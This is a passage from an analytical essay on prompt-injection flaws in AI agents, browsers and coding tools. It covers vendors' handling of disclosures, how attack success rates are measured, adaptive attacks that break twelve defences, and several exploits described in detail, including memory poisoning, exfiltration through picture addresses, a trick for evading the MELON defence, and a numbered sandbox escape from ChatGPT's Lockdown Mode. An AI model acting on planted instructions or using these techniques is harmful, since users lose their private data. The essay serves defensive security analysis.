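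Amazon fixed flaws as quickly but was much slower to tell its customers. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, a flaw was reported on the day Kiro was released, and Amazon fixed it within three weeks. For a flaw in Amazon Q, AWS asked Rehberger to delay publication by four weeks so that it could assign a CVE. The day before his post appeared, AWS decided against assigning one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger did not understand this, since the attack began with a hostile comment in a file that a developer asked the agent to explain. Microsoft had assigned a CVE to a flaw with the same effect.

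AWS eventually published a notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), dated 7 October. It lists the flaws and the versions that fix them, the first of which had been released almost twelve weeks earlier, but still gives no CVE numbers. AWS stressed that an attack required the user to have a chat open and to have deliberately given the agent access to the malicious file. That is true, but people normally use coding agents this way.

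Other companies hardly replied. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had promised in *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and to work on fixing valid ones. Rehberger reported that text on a web page could make Devin download and run malware, and that Devin could be tricked into sending out its users' access keys. Cognition acknowledged this after a few days but then, according to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, left several questions about a fix unanswered.

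At two projects, OpenHands and Cline, nobody seemed to be reading the reports. After Rehberger complained in public that no one was sorting the reports sent to OpenHands, the project confirmed that someone would look at the one about leaked access tokens, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*. But it did not reply when Rehberger asked again in June. Cline's developers closed a similar complaint on the day they acted on it but never discussed a repair, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. Months later, they ignored the warning that preceded the theft of their publishing key. Rehberger could find no channel for security reports at Manus and corresponded with ordinary customer support instead, according to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*.

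Willison suspected that companies mostly left flaws open when fixing them would make the tool much less useful. That could explain Devin, because an agent that can't reach the internet can do less of a programmer's work. But Cline and OpenHands leaked data by loading images from unknown servers, and a coding agent loses very little if it stops doing that. It seems more likely that the young companies behind those two tools had nobody responsible for security.

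But a shortage of staff can't explain the delay at OpenAI. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that he asked OpenAI for updates several times in the month before publication and received none. The way ChatGPT checked addresses had changed, possibly because a repair was in progress, but the check now ran where outsiders could not see it.

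### Old flaws in a new product

The makers of Windsurf, another coding agent in the series, received Rehberger's reports in May 2025. The security company Tenable (2025) also had trouble getting an answer from them. On 5 September Tenable suggested that the agent ask the user before fetching a web page. It asked for an update on 2 October and again on 9 October, four days before it planned to publish.

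In November Google released Antigravity, based on Windsurf code it had licensed for a reported $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that several of the flaws reported in May were still there, including data theft through images and through the tool for fetching web pages.

Rehberger also noticed that Google began documenting these flaws publicly only after researchers had started reporting them, in the week of the release. Antigravity's list of known issues is therefore weaker evidence of what Google knew on release day than it appears. Windsurf knew about the flaws, but no public record shows whether it told Google. Rehberger guessed that the release had caught Google's security team off guard.

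### Reports that companies turned away

In August 2024 PromptArmor told Slack that its AI assistant could leak private messages. Slack AI drew its answers from every message a user was allowed to see, including those in public channels the user had never joined. A malicious colleague could therefore post instructions for the assistant in a public channel. If another user later asked about an access key stored in a private conversation, the assistant would reply with a link that sent the key to the colleague when clicked.

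When PromptArmor reported a flaw involving private messages, Slack replied that all members of a workspace can search its public channels, and that this was intended. The reply was correct but did not address the private messages. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about a user for later conversations. In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a hostile web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue instead of a security flaw. A month later he sent a demonstration of an attack. The planted memory told ChatGPT to load an invisible picture with every answer and to include the conversation in the picture's web address. The attacker then received everything the user typed, in that conversation and in new ones.

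OpenAI partly fixed this in September 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the company blocked the pictures, but web pages could still plant memories. OpenAI had added a check on picture addresses in December 2023, but it protected only the web version because each app had to run the check itself. The iPhone app did not run it, and OpenAI then released Android and Mac apps with the same gap.

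Classifying a flaw as a safety issue is easier to defend when the report shows only that a model can be made to store or say something false. Anthropic responded more usefully when a researcher named Guan showed that the title of a proposed code change could make its GitHub agent run a harmless command. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic asked whether the same method could steal access keys, and Guan showed that it could.

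Notion's case shows that a company may not have seen a report it appears to have rejected. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack on the assistant in Notion, a program for shared documents. A job applicant's CV contains instructions in tiny white text. When a recruiter asks the assistant to update a list of candidates from the CV, the assistant inserts a picture from an outside site, with the whole list in the picture's address. Notion asks the recruiter whether to trust the site only after it has saved the change and the browser has requested the picture, so the attacker gets the salary expectations and interview notes whichever button the recruiter presses.

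PromptArmor reported this attack through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and learned five days later that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published the attack on 7 January 2026. Notion got in touch the same day and had a fix running that night. Apparently, HackerOne's staff had dismissed the report before it reached Notion's engineers, so the engineers had not ignored it, but Notion had chosen to have HackerOne screen researchers' reports.

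Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, emailed Cursor about a flaw in its coding tool and got no answer until Cursor's head of security explained that an automatic process had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which closed it as out of scope, reopened it after an objection, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, further questions got no reply, and Mindgard then published the flaw.

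### Repairs that leave something open

In July 2025, researchers at Brave found that Comet, a browser with an AI assistant from the company Perplexity, followed instructions hidden in web pages. In their demonstration, when a user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion, a planted comment led Comet to collect the user's email address and a one-time login code and post both publicly. Perplexity released a fix within days, but Brave tested it and found it incomplete. A later version seemed to fix the flaw, so Brave published its findings in August. It later added that further tests had found the flaw still not fully fixed. Brave makes a competing browser, but its retests were useful to Perplexity's customers, who could not otherwise have known that the first fix had failed.

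Some companies warn users about a flaw instead of fixing it. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* reports that Phantom Labs showed AWS in September 2025 that data could escape from a supposedly isolated space for running code through lookups of website names. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems, and in December decided to describe the risk in its documentation instead. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and the researcher received a $100 gift card for Amazon's merchandise shop.

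Google chose a similar remedy for an assistant in BigQuery, its data analysis service. An attacker could share a workspace containing planted instructions with someone at another company, and data the victim then requested would appear in the shared workspace. Google added an on-screen warning (Tenable, 2026), which at least appears where the danger is, unlike a line in a manual.

A large company can take months to fix a flaw fully. In December 2025, Varonis told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal data from a victim's Gmail, calendar and Google Drive after one click. Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026, as the newsletter tl;dr sec noted. A researcher who strictly followed a 90-day disclosure deadline would have published the flaw in March, while customers remained unprotected for another five months.

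### Which reports earn a bounty

Companies have understandable reasons for keeping their bounty rules narrow. They already know that their models can be fooled, and an attacker can reword planted text endlessly, so a company that paid for every wording could spend a great deal and learn little after the first few. These reasons are much weaker when a report identifies a specific way for data to leak, because closing it protects customers against every wording that relies on it.

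Companies can respond quite differently to the same report. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Using typed requests, they extracted the hidden system prompts from 81% to 93.5% of the applications, depending on the platform. About half of the leaked prompts contained an instruction not to reveal them.

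All six companies acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four recognised the risk but gave it no formal rating. Each position has some merit, because most of the leaked prompts revealed only how an application worked. But the prompts of about 17 applications (1.6%) contained secrets such as access keys. In one of these applications, a popular travel planner, a stranger could have run up charges on the developer's account with a mapping service. The developer should not have put the key in the prompt, but a company that knows how easily prompts leak on its platform could scan them for keys.

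The largest Western developers also differ on which flaws they accept as in scope. OpenAI's bug bounty policy, as quoted by Yang and colleagues, excludes model safety issues, but the company has fixed leaks of users' data, most recently in Codex. Anthropic first labelled Rehberger's report on Claude's file feature a model safety issue, then withdrew the label and accepted such data thefts as in scope, as TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* also reports.

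Bounty programmes commonly refuse to pay for flaws the company already knows about, even when they are in scope. Anthropic did not pay Ayush Paul for reporting a leak through Claude's page-fetching tool because it already knew of the leak. This rule prevents people from collecting money for known flaws, but researchers must take the company's word that it already knew, and they get no credit for the pressure their reports put on it to act. Microsoft was also already tracking the Copilot flaw that Rehberger reported.

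Google has paid for flaws before settling how to classify them. According to Tenable, in April 2025 it classed a leak of the personal details stored by Gemini as an "Abuse Risk" and awarded a bounty six days after the report. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 Google paid the company Pillar Security for a flaw in Antigravity's most secure mode, a flaw Google had fixed in 53 days. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI flaws, which rates a zero-click leak as critical, according to Rehberger. It also assigns CVEs to flaws in Copilot that customers can't patch themselves. Amazon had no public bounty when Rehberger reported the flaws in Q and Kiro, and its AI products weren't listed for reporting through HackerOne until he asked.

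Because bounties are so uncertain, many people who look for these flaws earn their living in other ways. PromptArmor ends its account of the Notion attack with an offer to monitor its readers' AI suppliers, and Varonis paid to advertise its Copilot finding in tl;dr sec. Such companies have little reason to write about attacks that failed.

Makers' fixes have confirmed many of the flaws that outside researchers reported, but the researchers' accounts of their correspondence with makers are harder to check, because the public usually sees only the researchers' side. After researchers published a flaw in Bob, IBM's coding agent, IBM said it could find no record that anyone had notified it directly, as Breached Company reports. A company that seems indifferent may sometimes have failed to respond because the report went to the wrong inbox.

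## How far can published robustness figures be trusted?

Companies that report a product's resistance to prompt injection usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Anthropic published a rate of 11.2% for its Chrome extension in August 2025, and zero for most of its newest models the following year. The extension became harder to attack, but Anthropic also changed the attacks, the number of tries and how it judged success. Any of these can change the rate a lot.

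### What changes an attack success rate

In a static test, testers replay a fixed collection of attack texts, many of which worked on some earlier model. A developer can train a new model on similar texts, so the model may pass the test and still fail against wording that was not in its training. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and rewrites the attack until it works. Anyone with an account can do much the same, so an adaptive test better reflects the real danger.

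The rate also depends on whether the testers count attempts or targets. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models and counted a model as broken if it leaked its secret even once. Dividing the successful messages by all messages sent would almost certainly have produced a lower percentage from the same conversations.

Anthropic's browser test results leave out attacks that the model did not encounter, for instance because it took a route that avoided the page with the planted text. The results therefore measure only the model's resistance, but a user's risk also depends on how often the agent opens such pages.

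Testers then have to decide whether each attack worked. They often use another language model for this, which can make mistakes or be misled by a trick in the text it evaluates. They also have to decide how much harm counts as success. An attack that makes an agent archive an unimportant email may count as much in the total as one that empties a bank account.

### Twelve defences against a persistent attacker

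In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Their automated attacks all worked in a loop, in which a program proposed an attack, tried it on the defended model and used the resulting score to choose the next attempt. In the search version, a language model repeatedly altered the most promising texts. In the reinforcement learning version, the researchers trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that worked. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

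| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Every case tested |
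| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the untrusted text disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

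MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard collection of attacks on agents. The search attack raised the rate to 96% in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% on AgentDojo for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching before they let the attacks adapt.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the material must have prompted them, so MELON raises an alarm. To evade MELON, an attacker who knew this only had to add a line to the material telling the model to behave normally when asked for a summary. The search program found that trick quickly once the researchers gave it a description of the defence.

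The filters failed because many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices, such as a policy that every calendar change requires deleting a file. A filter strict enough to stop these would also remove a lot of legitimate text.

The automated attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack. The search program had access to each filter's rating of how suspicious its text was, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. But the human contestants had less information and still succeeded in every setting they tried. On a selection of the tests, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

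Most of the 12 defences were research proposals, so the results don't give an attack success rate for any company's complete product. None used a design like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against careless attackers. They object to the low published figures because testing can expose flaws in a defence but can't prove there are none.

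### What many tries do to a small number

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2.87% per attempt, an attacker who tries 25 times has a 1 − 0.9713²⁵, or about 52%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If a few texts always work on a model and the rest never do, repeating a failed text gains nothing, and the formula overstates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

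An attacker can also use the same text against many people. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and 0.4% of them follow its instructions, 40 users lose their data, even though the attacker tried each person only once.

When a test records no successful attacks, the true success rate may be too low for the testers to have seen one. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 attempts would be (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%. Such a test therefore rules out rates above about 0.4% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. At a true rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a one in three chance of success.

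The limit is higher if the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the testers have learned no more than they would have from 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. If the outcomes vary between runs, the limit is somewhere between the earlier figure and 4%, depending on how much they vary.

Both limits also hold only if the tested attacks are a fair sample of the ones the product will face, and no formula can correct for a kind of attack the testers left out.

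### Claude Code's auto mode

The test with 720 attempts was a real one that Anthropic relied on in August 2026, when it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. In auto mode, a classifier reviews what the agent is about to do and blocks anything that looks destructive or doesn't fit the user's request. A second check looks for planted instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads.

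Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team plans the following week. Anthropic wrote that auto mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. Its staff went further elsewhere. Cat Wu had told Willison in a public interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

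The comparison with human reviewers is strong evidence, but only that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. In the study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, Willison, who doubts most of the other claims for auto mode, accepts that it is better than asking people to approve one request after another.

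The study tested the classifier on plainly dangerous commands that no attacker had tried to disguise. The classifier still missed 11% of these obvious mistakes.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks that worked, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, but that design also makes the figure useful to someone worried about attackers.

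Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a live system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

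Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted text could make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Anthropic's report of zero successful attacks is limited evidence that auto mode works. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two successes if three models faced 720 attempts each. The models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test could show hardly any benefit from adding it.

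Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results, so the attacks were adaptive for that model but static for the models that scored zero. This is a fair way to compare several models, because none of them faces attacks made specially for it, but it doesn't show how a persistent attacker would fare against Opus 5 in auto mode, the product Anthropic was selling. Anthropic was well placed to know the difference, since its announcement credits Nicholas Carlini, a leading author of *The Attacker Moves Second*, as a contributor.

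### Rehberger's attack

Willison asked for more independent confirmation the day after the announcement. He worried that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and that the program doing the downloading could be malicious. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch this.

On 26 August, Johann Rehberger published a broadly similar attack. According to Willison (2026), it got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to download and unpack an archive and then run code that used one of Python's standard components. That component needs a second one, which Python looked for first in the unpacked folder. The attacker had left a file of the same name there, so Python ran that file. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command to do so.

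Willison gives Rehberger's success rate as 80%. Crosley gives the counts behind this figure in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*: the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two forms of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were small. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. But even 28% is far above 4%, the highest rate compatible with the most cautious reading of the commissioned test.

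The two results probably concern different kinds of attack, so they don't contradict each other. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions. Readers of the discussion site Lobsters pointed out, and Willison agreed, that in Rehberger's attack the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. It carried out ordinary-looking steps in a folder where one of them had a hidden effect. A check for planted instructions has little to detect in such a case, and a check on whether each action suits the user's request may also miss the attack.

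That distinction helps defend Anthropic's figure, but customers lose the same files either way. Auto mode itself was also probably supposed to stop the attack. When Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026, its default rules, which Willison reproduced in part, listed downloading and running outside code among the actions to block.

Rehberger concluded that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, with limited network access and no access to passwords. Anthropic had written that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, and noted that the figures in its August post applied only to Claude Code.

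### One browser extension, three tests

Anthropic has published more figures about its Chrome extension than most companies publish about any product, so readers can see how the choice of test affects the figures.

When Anthropic announced the extension in August 2025, it tested 123 attacks in 29 scenarios. In one attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the second figure "a catastrophic failure rate". Both figures were for a mode that Anthropic did not recommend at the time, in which Claude acted without approval.

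In November, Anthropic replaced the fixed list with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported a success rate of 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. It said that even 1% was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about three-quarters of the environments. Successes were probably concentrated in a few environments, so the real proportion may have been much lower, but Anthropic's post doesn't include it.

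Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a third test. The newest models were scoring zero on the company's original test by then, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers.

| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 fixed attacks | Launch version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
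| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the best evidence here that an attack success rate means little unless you know which test produced it. With the best safeguards of November 2025, the same model had a rate of 1.4% on one set of attacks and 16.7% on another, nearly 12 times as high. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that had succeeded without them in the first test, but made almost no difference against the newer attacks in the second.

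The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic ran the later test with the model's extended reasoning switched on and used a different system for judging success. But Anthropic says the new judging system produces fewer false successes, which should have lowered the rate. The most likely explanation is that the safeguards used in 2025 recognised the attacks in use that year. To its credit, Anthropic published the unflattering figure itself.

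Opus 5 scored zero with the newest safeguards against today's attacks. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero, and Fable 5 scored 0.3%, all in scenarios Anthropic rates as low severity. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", and Opus 4.5's record is a reason not to assume that these models will do as well against next year's attacks.

On its help page, Anthropic makes a simpler claim, giving a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against tests that combine "known effective attack techniques". This wording closely resembles the description of the automated attacker from November 2025, against which Opus 4.5 had looked so good. The phrase is accurate, but few customers who read only this page will realise that the figure may not hold against new techniques.

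Anthropic has also changed the extension so that, by default, Claude takes actions it judges safe without asking the user, though users can switch this off. A mode that Anthropic did not recommend when the attack success rate was 11.2% has in effect become the default now that the reported rate is near zero. That is a reasonable use of better defences, but more now depends on the new figure being right.

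These rates also don't measure how much damage a successful attack can do. In *Claude in Chrome*, the security company Zenity Labs describes an attack that began with instructions planted in an email and used the extension's ability to run code inside web pages to take control of the victim's accounts on several platforms. The demonstration doesn't establish how often such an attack works.

### Can the companies' figures be compared?

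The large developers report their products' resistance to prompt injection in different forms and places. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and admitted that the evidence was a bit buried in its system card, the long technical report that accompanies a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on the subject. When Google announced its Gemini Spark agent in May 2026, the best information Willison could find was in a post for business customers. It described isolated machines and a gateway that checks outgoing traffic, and these design features can't be compared with a percentage.

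Two percentages are comparable only if the tests used the same attacks, tools and rules for success. Anthropic's own figures of 1.4% and 16.7% describe one model, yet they differ more than the figures for many pairs of competing products. The lowest published rate may come from the easiest test, so it could mislead customers who use it to choose a company.

The Trajectory Labs study avoided part of this problem by giving Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same scenarios and browser tools. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review on. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 42 successes with review on came from at least five scenarios.

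The study is good evidence that Claude resisted those attacks better in July 2026, but weaker evidence about the products people use. The testers left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before the results came out. Anthropic disclosed both of these limits. It also commissioned and published the study, and would have had little reason to publish it if Claude had done worse.

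That study has no similar head-to-head figure for Google. The closest result is from Nasr and colleagues, who got past Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, more than 90% of the time when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used an adaptive attack on an older model, so that rate isn't comparable with the 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol or the zero for Claude.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI made a different kind of claim for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and for personal accounts in June. The setting cuts off the routes by which stolen data could leave, which are the third part of the lethal trifecta, and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

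OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, meaning that fixed rules apply whatever text the model has read. ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode, file downloads, and the long research reports that ChatGPT compiles from the web, and it limits pictures in answers.

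Willison liked the design because attackers cannot use prompts to override such a rule. But he also concluded that ChatGPT's normal settings do not provide strong protection against data theft by a determined attacker, since people who need that protection have to switch on a special mode.

OpenAI more or less concedes this. When it announced Lockdown Mode, it also announced "Elevated Risk" labels for some network features, and wrote that these carry risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. But it also wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and is meant for executives and security teams at prominent organisations. The Decoder quoted a line from OpenAI's help pages describing prompt injection as "not currently a major risk". The current version no longer includes that line and calls prompt injection "a known security risk".

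A sensible argument for leaving the mode off by default is that someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners would lose live search and agent mode to prevent a theft that has few confirmed victims. The argument is weaker where it depends on attackers choosing prominent targets. Some do, for example by emailing a chief executive, but others plant text on a public web page and will take data from anyone whose assistant reads it.

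The promise also has limits that a user could easily miss. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, users can turn it off for a single chat, and planted text can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Connected apps may stay available in workplaces where an administrator manages the accounts. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't escape, and mentions "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" as one way it might.

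The security company Check Point found such a route. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page that appears in a chat. Because a page can contain hostile code, ChatGPT displays it in a sandbox that can't read the user's data or contact outside sites without permission.

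1. The attacker gets a hostile page into the conversation through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat.
2. The page tries to open a new window. ChatGPT intercepts direct attempts to do this, but the sandbox's underlying rules still allow new windows and let them escape its restrictions.
3. The page therefore creates a second frame inside itself, where the command for opening windows still works normally.
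4. The new window is outside the sandbox, so it can send the contents of the chat to the attacker.

In the desktop app, the theft needed no click from the user. The attacker also controlled what the window displayed and could have used it to offer malware disguised as a ChatGPT update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details became public on 5 November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its servers. A week before Check Point's report, Parameter Labs had described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. Through that flaw, a victim who opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account.

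Check Point defeated the purpose of the setting but did not strictly disprove OpenAI's statement about browsing, because the data left through a different channel. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that such controls are "only as strong as the wider application environment around them".

A fixed rule is easier to disprove than a success rate like 5.83%, because one counterexample is enough, but it is also easier to repair. In this case, engineers could find the faulty rule, change it and check that the new one held. After a successful prompt injection, a company can train its model against the text that worked, but it can't be sure the model will resist the next rewording.

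### How much have the models improved?

The models have improved a lot, even if particular figures deserve scepticism. The fairest way to measure the improvement is to compare two models on the same attacks. On Anthropic's current browser test, without any added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. An attacker picking attacks at random would need about six attempts on average to succeed against the older model and about 26 against the newer one. The extra attempts are a real obstacle to anyone who can't automate them or who risks discovery with each one.

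The 6,000 failed attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's OpenClaw email assistant are useful evidence because no AI company ran the contest. The emails still cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the account because so many arrived.

If all 6,000 attempts had been independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.05%. Counting each of the 2,000 contestants once would raise that limit to 0.15%. Either figure is impressive for a model reading mail from strangers who were openly trying to trick it. The contestants could at least change their approach, which isn't possible in a test that uses fixed attack texts.

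The assistant had an easier job than most products, though. Its instructions specifically forbade it to reveal passwords, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. A commercial assistant often has to act on an email's contents, for example by moving a meeting or paying an invoice, so it cannot refuse all such requests. The contestants were also volunteers with limited patience.

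Better models have made careless attacks much less likely to succeed, and those are the only attacks many users will ever face. There is much less evidence that these models resist a skilled attacker who studies one product for weeks, because companies rarely publish tests of this kind.

### What a checkable claim would state

A reader can check an attack success rate only if the company names the product version, model and settings it tested, and gives the number of scenarios, the number of tries at each, and how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. A rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, or that they succeed once in a hundred tries in every scenario. In the second case, an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed in any scenario.

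Anyone who publishes a robustness figure should describe the attackers as carefully as the product. The description should cover whether they could practise on the version now on sale, whether they knew how its defences worked, and how much time or money they had. The publisher should also define a successful attack, count attempts that never reached the model or explain why they were left out, and list the kinds of attack that the testers excluded. The figure needs a date, because it becomes outdated as attackers learn, and the name of whoever paid for the testing.

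Anthropic disclosed most of this about the Trajectory Labs test, including the version numbers and the model used for tuning, which is more than many companies do. But the headline result was that no attack succeeded. A checkable version would be that in July 2026, planted instructions tuned on Opus 4.7 failed in all 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against three newer models in auto mode. A customer could tell from that sentence that nobody had reported tuning attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode, and that the test did not include attacks without planted instructions, such as Rehberger's.

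To check a claim like the one for Lockdown Mode, outside researchers need a full list of the ways data can still leave while the setting is on, including connected apps, previews and other products on the same account. They don't need a success rate. They can test each route on the list, and if they find one that isn't listed, the claim is false.

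## Why do companies release products with known weaknesses?

A company that knows its product has a security weakness can delay the release, remove the dangerous features or launch anyway. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that launching anyway is often rational, and that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He was writing about ordinary software, and some parts of his argument fit AI agents better than others. The dollar figures in the examples below are hypothetical.

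### Buyers can't see what they are paying for

Anderson takes one explanation from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. The sellers know which are which but the buyers don't, so the buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

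A software company can face the same problem. Suppose it could launch an email agent now, or spend three months and $20 million making it secure. A million people would pay $120 for a secure agent and $80 for an insecure one. If buyers can tell the difference, the company earns $100 million by waiting and $80 million by launching now. If they can't, and guess that half of all such agents are secure, they will pay $100 for either kind. The company then earns $100 million by launching now and $80 million by waiting, even though its customers value the security at twice what it costs.

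Buyers of AI agents are in much this position, since even specialists can't compare the companies' published attack success rates. But Meta delayed Muse for months to work on security, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that companies won't bother with security at all. Meta also promoted the result, as the headline *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (Wheatley, 2026) reflects. Companies evidently believe that security attracts customers, but a company with weak protections can also advertise its product as secure, and most customers can't check.

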